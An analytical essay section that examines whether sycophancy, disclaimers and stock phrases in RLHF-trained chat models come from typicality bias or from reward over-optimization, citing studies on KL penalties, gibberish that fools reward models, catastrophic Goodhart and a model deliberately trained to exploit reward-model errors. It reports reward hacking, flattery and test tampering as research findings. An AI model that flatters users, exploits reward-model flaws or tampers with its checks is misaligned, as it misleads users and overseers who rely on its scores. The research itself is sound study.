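The formula also favors stock phrases over specific ones. Suppose one fixed caveat opens 5% of replies, and the other 95% begin in 95 different ways, each with a probability of 1%. With $\gamma = 3$, the caveat's share rises to 57%, because the remaining probability is split among so many wordings. If the other 95% all began in the same way, the caveat would fall to about one reply in 7,000. Typicality bias can therefore turn a fairly rare phrase into boilerplate, but only if the phrase is already more common than any single alternative.

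### Evidence from raters

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether raters found the more predictable reply more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more predictable than its rival won about 59% of the time. The more agreeable reply won about as often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties.

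Two replies can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear prose is often more predictable, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing. In a second check, five smaller base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs from four preference datasets. The researchers did not match those pairs for quality either, and GPT-4 had supplied the judgments in one of the datasets.

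The estimates are also hard to use in the formula because they are based on a reply's average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), while $\gamma$ depends on the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token is only about 0.003 for the whole reply. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is then 1.03 instead of 6.7, which would barely change the shares of the four openings. A $\gamma$ of 3 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.0014.

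Penalties that weak do occur. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$, although the number means little unless the scale of the reward is known. The measured bias could therefore produce strong sharpening in some training runs and almost none in others.

### Why "mode-seeking" is a poor explanation

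Researchers often attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own replies. Reverse KL has a reputation for being "mode-seeking", meaning that a policy minimizing it settles on one peak of a distribution and ignores the rest.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation comes from a special case. If one fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, the curve cannot cover both well, and minimizing the reverse KL places it on one of them. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks. Training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, which is the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If perfect training still produces a collapsed policy, the reason is that the target had only one large peak to begin with. The shape of the target follows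 from

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, the last term is zero and their relative probability never changes, however small $\beta$ is. Four openings with equal scores would stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The sharpening in Zhang and colleagues' model therefore comes from the raters' preference for familiar text, which makes the scores unequal. The KL penalty itself works against collapse, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues. In that paper's account, the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing the average reward.

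A weak penalty turns even a slight difference in scores into a huge difference in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.1 points makes one reply about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. Any source of unequal scores can have this effect, so a model's loss of variety is not by itself evidence of typicality bias.

GX-Chen and colleagues also give an example in which a rarer reply scores higher than a common one. The common reply has a reference probability of about 1.7% and a score of 0.75, while the rarer one has a probability of about 0.26% and a score of 1. The common reply is more likely when the penalty strength $\beta$ is above 0.13, and the rarer one is more likely below that. A strong penalty therefore keeps a policy close to ordinary replies regardless of which replies score highest, but under a weak penalty, replies stay ordinary only if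 the highest-scoring ones happen to be common.

### Most probable, typical and familiar

As $\gamma$ grows, the formula concentrates on the reference model's most probable reply, called the *mode*. The mode is often strange, although one might expect it to be the most ordinary reply.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) explains why with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are roughly $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so anyone who flips the coin will see a mixture and will almost certainly never see 100 heads. The *typical set* consists of the outcomes that one would expect to see. In the definition that *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) uses, an outcome $y$ is typical if

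$$\big|-\ln P(y) - H\big| < \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average value of $-\ln P$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. The mode is usually too probable to qualify.

Language models have the same property. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that the most probable output, or mode, of several models was often empty. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt. These failures were more common with open-ended prompts than with factual questions that have one answer. The explanation resembles the one for stock phrases, since the good answers to an open question share the probability, while there is only one way to write nothing. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found that a translation model's mode was empty for 51.8% of sentences.

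A policy rewarded only for typicality could converge on the single most typical reply, even if that reply were empty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this outcome by restricting their argument to meaningful replies of roughly equal usefulness. Real raters also reject empty replies, so the reward for usefulness keeps the policy from reaching that extreme. The claim that training converges on safe, ordinary replies therefore depends on raters noticing when a reply is useless.

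Sharpening can make text unusual well before it reaches the mode. A $\gamma$ of 3 raises the coin's chance of heads from 60% to 77%. Each flip is still an ordinary head or tail, but the original coin gives 77 or more heads in 100 flips only about once in 4,000 attempts. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls strings of this kind "over-typical" and proves that they make up a vanishing fraction of all long grammatical strings.

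Strictly speaking, typicality bias is a preference for probable text, not for the typical set. Neither quite matches what people find familiar. Advice to consult a doctor, for example, is familiar but improbable in a reply about thickening soup. *Locally Typical Sampling* warns that the mathematical definition of typicality does not pick out the strings that people would consider typical.

### Dull replies before reward models

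Dialogue systems gave bland replies years before developers trained them against reward models. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that neural systems tended to give safe, commonplace answers such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. They blamed the objective of finding a reply that is probable given the message. "I don't know" is a passable response to almost anything, while a specific reply suits few messages and has to share probability with many other specific replies. Li and colleagues got more varied and appropriate conversations by favoring replies closely tied to the message.

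*Learning from Perturbations* (2021) proposes another cause, the large number of generic replies in the training text. *AvgOut* (2020) reviews several rival theories, including that the models had too little background knowledge or were overconfident.

No rater had rewarded these replies, so a bland answer alone is not evidence of a reward-model exploit. Vague or noncommittal answers from a modern chat model could have similar origins. The parallel is weaker for "I don't know" itself, because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually penalize expressions of doubt. It is weaker still for flattery and agreement, because a sycophantic reply depends on who is asking and what they believe, whereas the early systems gave much the same answer to everyone.

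### Does typicality explain agreement?

A sycophantic model tells one user "Yes, modern art is lazy" and another "Yes, modern art takes great skill." These sentences are about equally ordinary, so a general preference for familiar text cannot explain why each user gets a different one. The formula can explain it because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a reply given the prompt, and the prompt contains the user's opinion. If agreement is the typical reply under the reference model, sharpening will make it more common.

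Earlier studies disagree about whether models tend to agree with users before reward training. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found it in large base versions of Google's PaLM. But the blogger nostalgebraist found almost none in OpenAI's base models. In a rerun reported in the comments on nostalgebraist's post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and davinci-002 52.6%, where 50% would mean no tendency either way.

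Yao and colleagues reconcile some of these results by separating two behaviors. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with or without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim shifted the odds of each answer. Every base model moved toward the option named in the claim. The models also gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers compared each base model with its released descendant on ten such contrasts across four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

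Much of this shift happened because words in the prompt become more likely in the answer, not because of deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse any answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

Base models don't typically give in to objections, but the released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" This behavior can still be typical of the reference model, because reward training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

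Yang and colleagues' stage-by-stage scores show how common sycophancy is by then. In the table, "opinions" is the percentage of answers that side with the user's stated view. "Social" averages several measures, such as how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
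| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

These figures partly support the typicality reading, since agreeing with the user was already the usual reply when preference training began. But they give little sign of sharpening. If a model validates the user in 75% of its replies to a prompt and corrects the user in the rest, a $\gamma$ of 3 should raise the figure to about 96%. The social scores instead fell slightly in two of the three model families and rose by four points in the third. Averages can hide some sharpening, because a score of 75% could also come from a model that always validates the user on three-quarters of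 prompts and never on the others, and sharpening would not change that model's score.

Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 models gave in to objections more often after preference training, which is harder to reconcile with typicality. Giving in was a minority response before that training, and sharpening should usually make a minority response rarer. Stock wording can't explain the rise either, because the models answered with single letters.

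Sycophancy and the loss of variety also arise at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. In Yang and colleagues' models, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The studies used different models, but if sycophancy and lost variety were one process, one would expect them to appear together.

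Zhang and colleagues could reply that their psychological account covers agreement directly, since people question information less when it fits their beliefs, and a reply that agrees with the user is familiar in this sense. But "familiar" then means little more than "agreeable", and a base model's log-probability does not measure how well a reply fits the rater's beliefs.

### Were flattery and disclaimers already probable?

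Typicality can explain flattery and disclaimers only if the reference model was already likely to produce them. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions word by word. At most positions, both rank the same word first. They differ mainly in style, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers, and the fine-tuned model's first choice is usually among the base model's top five. *Nudging* (2024) finds that the two kinds of model differ most where the base model is least certain. These results suggest that fine-tuning often settles choices that the base model left open.

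However, they don't show that disclaimers were typical. Disclaimers stand out in the comparison because fine-tuning made them more likely, so the base model would often have written something else. The "top five" result describes most positions in a reply and may not hold for the start of a disclaimer. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes which complete reply is the most probable. It could promote a disclaimer only if that wording was already the most probable of many alternatives, as in the example with 95 other openings. The comparison also includes the effects of SFT, during which a model may simply copy disclaimers from example answers.

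The closest evidence on flattery concerns emotional validation, which rose sharply during SFT in all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied. Accepting a user's doubtful premise, by contrast, was already common in the base models. In each family, the four training datasets that most strongly activated the internal sycophancy pattern also came from SFT. Datasets built around personas, often with named characters and cheerful words such as "glad", tended to score high. SFT also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

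Some pretraining text may carry the effects of earlier reward training. People have posted many chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and a base model trained on them may learn to produce praise, agreement and disclaimers when it writes as an assistant. These habits would look typical in the new model even if an older model had learned them from its reward. The near-neutral results for OpenAI's davinci, which predates ChatGPT, fit this account. But PaLM also predates ChatGPT, and its large base versions still agreed with users, so these conversations cannot be the only source.

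SFT data offers a more direct route, because stronger chat models wrote much of it. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains replies people wrote on Reddit. It activated the sycophancy pattern less than the SFT data or preference data of any of the three families. This fits the idea that text from chat models carries extra sycophancy, though people on Reddit may just be blunter than most.

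Disclaimers are the clearest counterexample to the typicality reading. They almost vanished from medical answers between 2022 and 2025, while the web filled with examples of chatbots saying they were AI language models and not doctors. If training mainly amplified what was common in the text models learn from, disclaimers should have become more frequent, so whatever removed them had a stronger effect than familiarity.

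### How much familiarity explains

Fein and colleagues measured one kind of familiarity by testing whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. They took 2,400 prompts with two replies each and calculated how predictable each reply was to each of ten language models, relative to its median predictability to the other models. They correlated this relative predictability with the scores from their five reward models.

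The correlations were weak, averaging between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, or roughly 1% of the variation in how replies rank. Correlations with individual language models reached 0.2–0.4, or 4–16% of the variation, but some were negative, meaning the reward model gave a recognizable style lower scores. A policy may therefore gain or lose a little by sounding like a certain model, depending on which reward model scores it.

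Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a reply predictable to all ten models, so these results limit only the role of model-specific style, not that of familiarity in general. The best estimate for general familiarity still comes from HelpSteer, where a clear advantage in predictability raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. An effect of that size could decide between equally good jokes or openings, and a weak enough KL penalty could make the winner nearly universal. A stronger preference, such as the one Chatbot Arena voters showed for agreement with invalid moral claims, would easily outweigh it.

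Models' stock choices are not always familiar to people, either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Google's Gemma models favor the character name Elara, while other models favor Elias. Few readers will have met anyone named Elara, and if the names reflected a shared human taste for the familiar, one would expect the models to agree on a more common one. The $\gamma$ formula can accommodate the difference because it sharpens each model's own distribution, which may already favor a name that most people would find unusual.

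## The case that these are extreme solutions

Optimizing a learned score can produce text that no person would write. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2020, and in 2026 a search found meaningless strings that a leading reward model scores above careful answers. Flattery looks nothing like such text, but it could be an early stage of the same process if training moves toward the highest-scoring replies and only the KL penalty or the starting model keeps it from reaching them.

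### Where over-optimization has led

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. They varied the KL penalty and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

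In his own summary, one poster says that he is 28, lives in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. An over-optimized policy's summary of the same post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a crude demand for change. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend follow much the same template, with the misspelling "thoghtwise", a triple question mark and a closing plea for help. Most of these summaries still convey roughly what the post was about, but they are badly written.

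The policy that produced these samples had a KL divergence of 250 from its reference model, so a typical summary was about $10^{108}$ times as likely as before training. Best-of-N sampling could not have found it, since that method makes no summary more than N times as likely.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has recalled a similar accident with a model rewarded for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, though at least once the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This is an anecdote without published counts. Unlike the garbled summaries, any one of these stories could have passed as ordinary, so only someone who read several would have noticed a problem.

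Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in quality more exactly by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. Its choices between replies supplied the training data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized policies against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

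$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constant $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ reflects how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak under the best-of-N formula, or four times its KL divergence. It falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance under the reinforcement learning formula, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

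Larger reward models delayed the decline. A larger policy did not make it start sooner, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. That is slight evidence against the idea that a more capable model finds worse extremes, though a comparison of two small models isn't conclusive. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and did not produce better replies at a given distance from the starting policy.

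Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. But their experiment uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it can only show where the reward model fails to copy the gold model's preferences. If real raters like false agreement, their scores could keep rising as sycophancy grows.

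The pattern also holds for models later than 2022 and for training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a new law that accounts for the KL divergence and the amount of preference data. It explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

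The most extreme recent example is gibberish. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) searched for text that would score highly on the Skywork model that ranks first on RewardBench 2, with no readability requirement or KL penalty.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
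| Optimized gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 100% |

The highest-scoring text consists of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages. Random tokens score badly, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. Its highest scores go to text that only a search would find, much as Yudkowsky's hypothesis predicts. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such text, since it ran without the constraints that normally keep a policy close to readable text.

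### When a strange reply overtakes an ordinary one

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong those restraints are in theory. Take a class of strange replies $e$ and a class of ordinary replies $c$, and suppose that all replies within a class have the same score. Comparing their optimal probabilities shows that the strange replies become more common than the ordinary ones when

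$$r(e) - r(c) > \beta \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary reply of type $c$ one time in 20 and a strange one of type $e$ one time in $10^{12}$. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is about 24.6, so the strange replies need a lead of about 2.5 points at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.5 at $\beta = 0.02$.

The penalty grows with the logarithm of a reply's rarity, so it is a weaker barrier than the raw probabilities suggest. Making the strange replies another million times rarer would raise the required lead by only $13.8\beta$, or 0.28 points at $\beta = 0.02$. Even so, a lead of 0.24 points, about the largest that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, would be enough only if $\beta$ were below 0.01. A typical stylistic preference will make a common phrase more frequent long before it can make such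 a rare reply likely.

If scores vary within a class, each $r$ in the condition becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over that class. When $\beta$ is small, this value depends mostly on the best-scoring replies. A strange reply then has to score higher than very good ordinary replies, not just average ones.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that would score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one was 133 tokens long and scored at most about 2.6 points above the average reply from Llama 2. Its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340, which makes it roughly as improbable as 133 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

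By the condition above, this string would outweigh average replies only at a $\beta$ below 0.002. Kwa and colleagues also calculated that a policy producing it in 1% of replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama 2 and gain less than 0.03 points on average. Keeping only the best one in roughly 630,000 of Llama's ordinary replies would raise the score far more for the same divergence.

The newer gibberish is a stronger candidate for the optimum, because it scores as much as 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If such a string were 2,048 tokens long (the limit in that experiment) and as improbable per token as the one Kwa and colleagues found, its extra reward would outweigh the KL penalty at a $\beta$ below about 0.0013. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. This is a rough comparison, since reward models use different scales and repeated fragments are more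 probable than random tokens. But it suggests that the theoretical optimum could contain nonsense at settings developers use. If developers' models do not produce such nonsense, the KL penalty may not be the main reason.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty sometimes fails completely, however strict it is. Kwa and colleagues treat the learned score as the sum of a reply's true value and an error, and ask how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of that threshold. Wealth is a familiar example, with a few fortunes thousands of times larger than the average. Height is light-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

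If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from that model. Suppose the policy assigns a total probability of $1/t$ to replies that score above $t$. These replies add at least about one point to the average score, however high $t$ is. The table compares the divergence required when the score exceeds $t$ under the reference model with probability $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and with probability $e^{-t}$, which is not.

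| Threshold t | Replies above t in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

When the distribution of rewards has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while barely changing from the original model. If the high scores come entirely from errors, the policy doesn't become any more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

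Real reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed errors. When the researchers scored 16,000 texts sampled from a Llama chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. For one of the two reward models, it was less clear whether scores for random tokens were light-tailed, but a chat model almost never produces such text. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but don't prove it, and no test can cover every possible string.

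Heavy tails would also be a poor explanation for flattery. They would lead to a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces something with an extremely high score, whereas flattery and agreement earn a small bonus in many replies.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to a reply's true value, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the replies. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are related in practice. In one of their examples, large errors affect only replies of middling value. The highest scores then go to middling replies that the reward model overrates, however strict the selection.

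That example is much closer to sycophancy. A reward model can overrate a flattering reply of ordinary quality because of its tone and score it above a better one, even though the flattering reply doesn't look strange. Optimization goes wrong here because the reward model misjudges a particular kind of reply, which doesn't have to be an extreme string.

### Three senses of "extreme"

People who call a model's behavior extreme may mean one of three things. A *strange reply* looks bizarre on its own, like the garbled summaries. An *intense dose* takes a normal feature too far, such as calling someone a genius when complimenting their essay. A *universal feature* appears in every reply, even if each instance is mild. The wedding stories had a universal feature, but few of them were strange replies.

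There is a mathematical reason to expect something extreme from any maximizer, but it concerns only how often a reply appears. For one prompt, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose three replies score 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Every bit of probability moved to the first reply raises the total, so the best policy gives that reply every time. Geometrically, the possible policies form a triangle with one reply at each corner, and a linear function on a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner. If two replies tie for the top score, mixtures of them do equally well, but each corner is still among the best policies.

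Without a KL penalty, some optimal policy is always a corner of the space of policies, meaning that it gives a single reply to each prompt. This is true whether the highest-scoring reply is gibberish or "Happy to help!", and even if the reward is accurate, since a perfectly accurate reward for answers to an arithmetic question would also favor one best reply. With a KL penalty, the optimum moves off the corner, and every reply the reference model could give keeps some probability.

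The corner argument is therefore weak evidence for edge instantiation, which predicts that the solution itself will look odd to people. The argument also applies to each prompt separately, so it can explain why a model tells the same joke whenever someone asks for one. But a model will give a compliment on every prompt only if the best-scoring reply to each one contains a compliment.

A universal feature can still look strange if it is arbitrary enough. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several generations, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A single "little goblin" could be charming, but use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more.

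OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without those words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt.

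The increase in goblin mentions that OpenAI reported is a good argument for treating style habits as exploits of a reward. Nobody wanted the goblins, and a shared preference for familiar text cannot easily explain why a model would mention pigeons and ogres. But no individual reply had to be bizarre, and OpenAI reports how much the words increased, not that they appeared in most replies. The case shows that a small bonus can spread an odd feature through ordinary prose, but not that it produces a policy near the limit of what is possible.

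The table applies the three senses to the habits in question.

| Habit | Strange reply | Intense dose | Universal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Rarely | Yes, in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 | No. Four recent models overpraised in 12–32% of replies |
| Agreement | Rarely | Sometimes, as when GPT-4o urged impulsive actions | Nearly, on some tests. Three open models sided with the user's opinion in 92–94% of answers |
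| Uncertainty markers | No | In isolated cases, such as InstructGPT's pumpkin answer | No. Public reward models usually penalize them |
| Disclaimers | No | Little evidence | No. Under 1% of medical answers had one by 2025 |

Flattery is best described as extreme in intensity. The April 2025 model reportedly called a user divine, which goes well beyond polite encouragement and probably beyond what most raters would choose if they noticed it. Agreement comes closest to being universal, but it was already common before preference training, so the reward explains only part of its final rate. Caveats don't fit any sense of "extreme" well.

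Flattery also most plausibly leads to stranger outcomes by becoming more intense. Further optimization should make praise absurd if the learned score keeps rising as praise gets stronger, but praise should stop intensifying if the score peaks at a moderate compliment. The length example shows that a reward model can keep favoring more of a feature after it stops improving the response. The 2024 study of training without a separate reward model also found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Even weak optimization may therefore be enough to push a simple feature too far.

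### Does training search for the maximum?

Edge instantiation assumes that something searches for the highest-scoring solution, as the agent with the cauldron does. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily create an agent that does this. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behavior, and isn't a goal that training gives the model. Training therefore can't reinforce a solution the model has never produced, however high it would score.

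The basic update in reinforcement learning supports him. Leaving out the KL penalty, training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. The update makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, but it averages only over replies that the current policy produces. A particular reply with a probability of one in $10^{12}$ would turn up about once in 100,000 training runs of ten million replies each. In nearly all of those runs, its score would have no effect, even if it were the highest in existence.

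This would explain why developers can use very weak KL penalties without getting gibberish. The overtaking condition describes the result of perfect training, which real training may never reach. On Turner's account, a chat model flatters out of habit, because it sometimes flattered during training and those replies scored well, rather than because it is looking for the most rewarding thing to say.

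However, each update changes the model's later replies, so training can lead to replies that the model would almost never have produced at the start. Suppose a strange style consists of twelve quirks, each appearing independently in 10% of replies. All twelve appear together in one of every $10^{12}$ replies. But an average reply has one or two, so if each quirk slightly increases the reward by itself, training can make them all more common separately. Once each quirk appears in 90% of replies, 28% of replies contain all twelve.

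The garbled summaries probably developed gradually, since the starting model would never have written one by chance. Training can make such a gradual change only if the intermediate steps also raise the reward. If the bonus came only when all twelve quirks appeared together, training would almost certainly miss it. Training can reach flattery easily, because a model already produces polite, warm and effusive replies, and each is a short step from the last. Turner's argument therefore makes sudden jumps to strange replies unlikely, but it gives much less reason to rule out intense flattery.

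Common training methods can also amplify very small advantages. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues used, the model writes several replies to each prompt. Training then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight replies contains a compliment and scores 0.01 points higher than seven otherwise equal replies, its standardized score is about 2.6, the same as if the compliment had added ten points. Replies usually differ in other ways that affect their scores much more, but when they have become very similar, the small bonus can determine the update.

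Some of the search for approval also happens outside the model, so a model can be selected for winning approval even if it never searches for it. Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring response, though only from N samples. Developers compare finished models and release the one that does best, and OpenAI relied partly on users' approval when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The most direct challenge to Turner would be a model that had learned what its reward model scores highly and acted on it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built one for an experiment on auditing models for hidden objectives. They taught a language model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that training had never reinforced, apparently because it had learned that reward models rate such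 behavior highly.

The limits of sampling matter much less for a model like this, because it can go straight to a high-scoring behavior that it knows only from its training text. That makes it closer to the agent that edge instantiation assumes. The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the training to use it, so it doesn't show that ordinary chat models flatter for this reason. Sycophancy in small open models that had not yet learned from any preference data is hard to explain as a pursuit of reward. It is less clear whether that explanation fits more capable models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about RLHF and its faults.

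### Do exploits have to be atypical?

Some researchers count sycophancy among the results of extreme optimization. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model compresses many human values into one number, and that this preserves simple features such as length and deference better than it preserves truth. A policy can produce these features more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Strong optimization then pushes the policy into "low-density regions", kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where such features dominate the score.

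The survey ranks sycophancy as the mildest of four levels of exploitation. At the most serious level, a system tampers with the tests or tools that developers use to check it. If all four levels come from the same process, flattery is an early warning of more serious exploitation.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a similar assumption about best-of-N sampling. They argue that as N grows, selection favors atypical replies that the reward model cannot judge reliably. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, so that a large prediction error marks a reply as atypical. They then sampled up to 512 answers per reasoning problem from a small Llama model and chose among them using the reward model's score, typicality, or both.

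| Method of choosing | School math: best accuracy | School math: at N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best accuracy | BigBench-Hard: at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Typicality only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Choosing the most typical answer worked better than choosing the one with the highest score, and it prevented most of the decline. So in these tests, the answers that the reward model overrated were unusual. However, the tests used problems with checkable solutions, and the detector had learned what is typical only from school math.

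Sycophantic replies are not obviously extreme in the same way. Zhang and colleagues contrast their gibberish with earlier exploits such as length and flattery, whose results "still look like reasonable text" even to a careful reader. The models that Yang and colleagues examined usually agreed with users even before preference training, so such replies were not rare. Optimization can amplify them, as Shapira and colleagues showed, without producing unfamiliar kinds of text.

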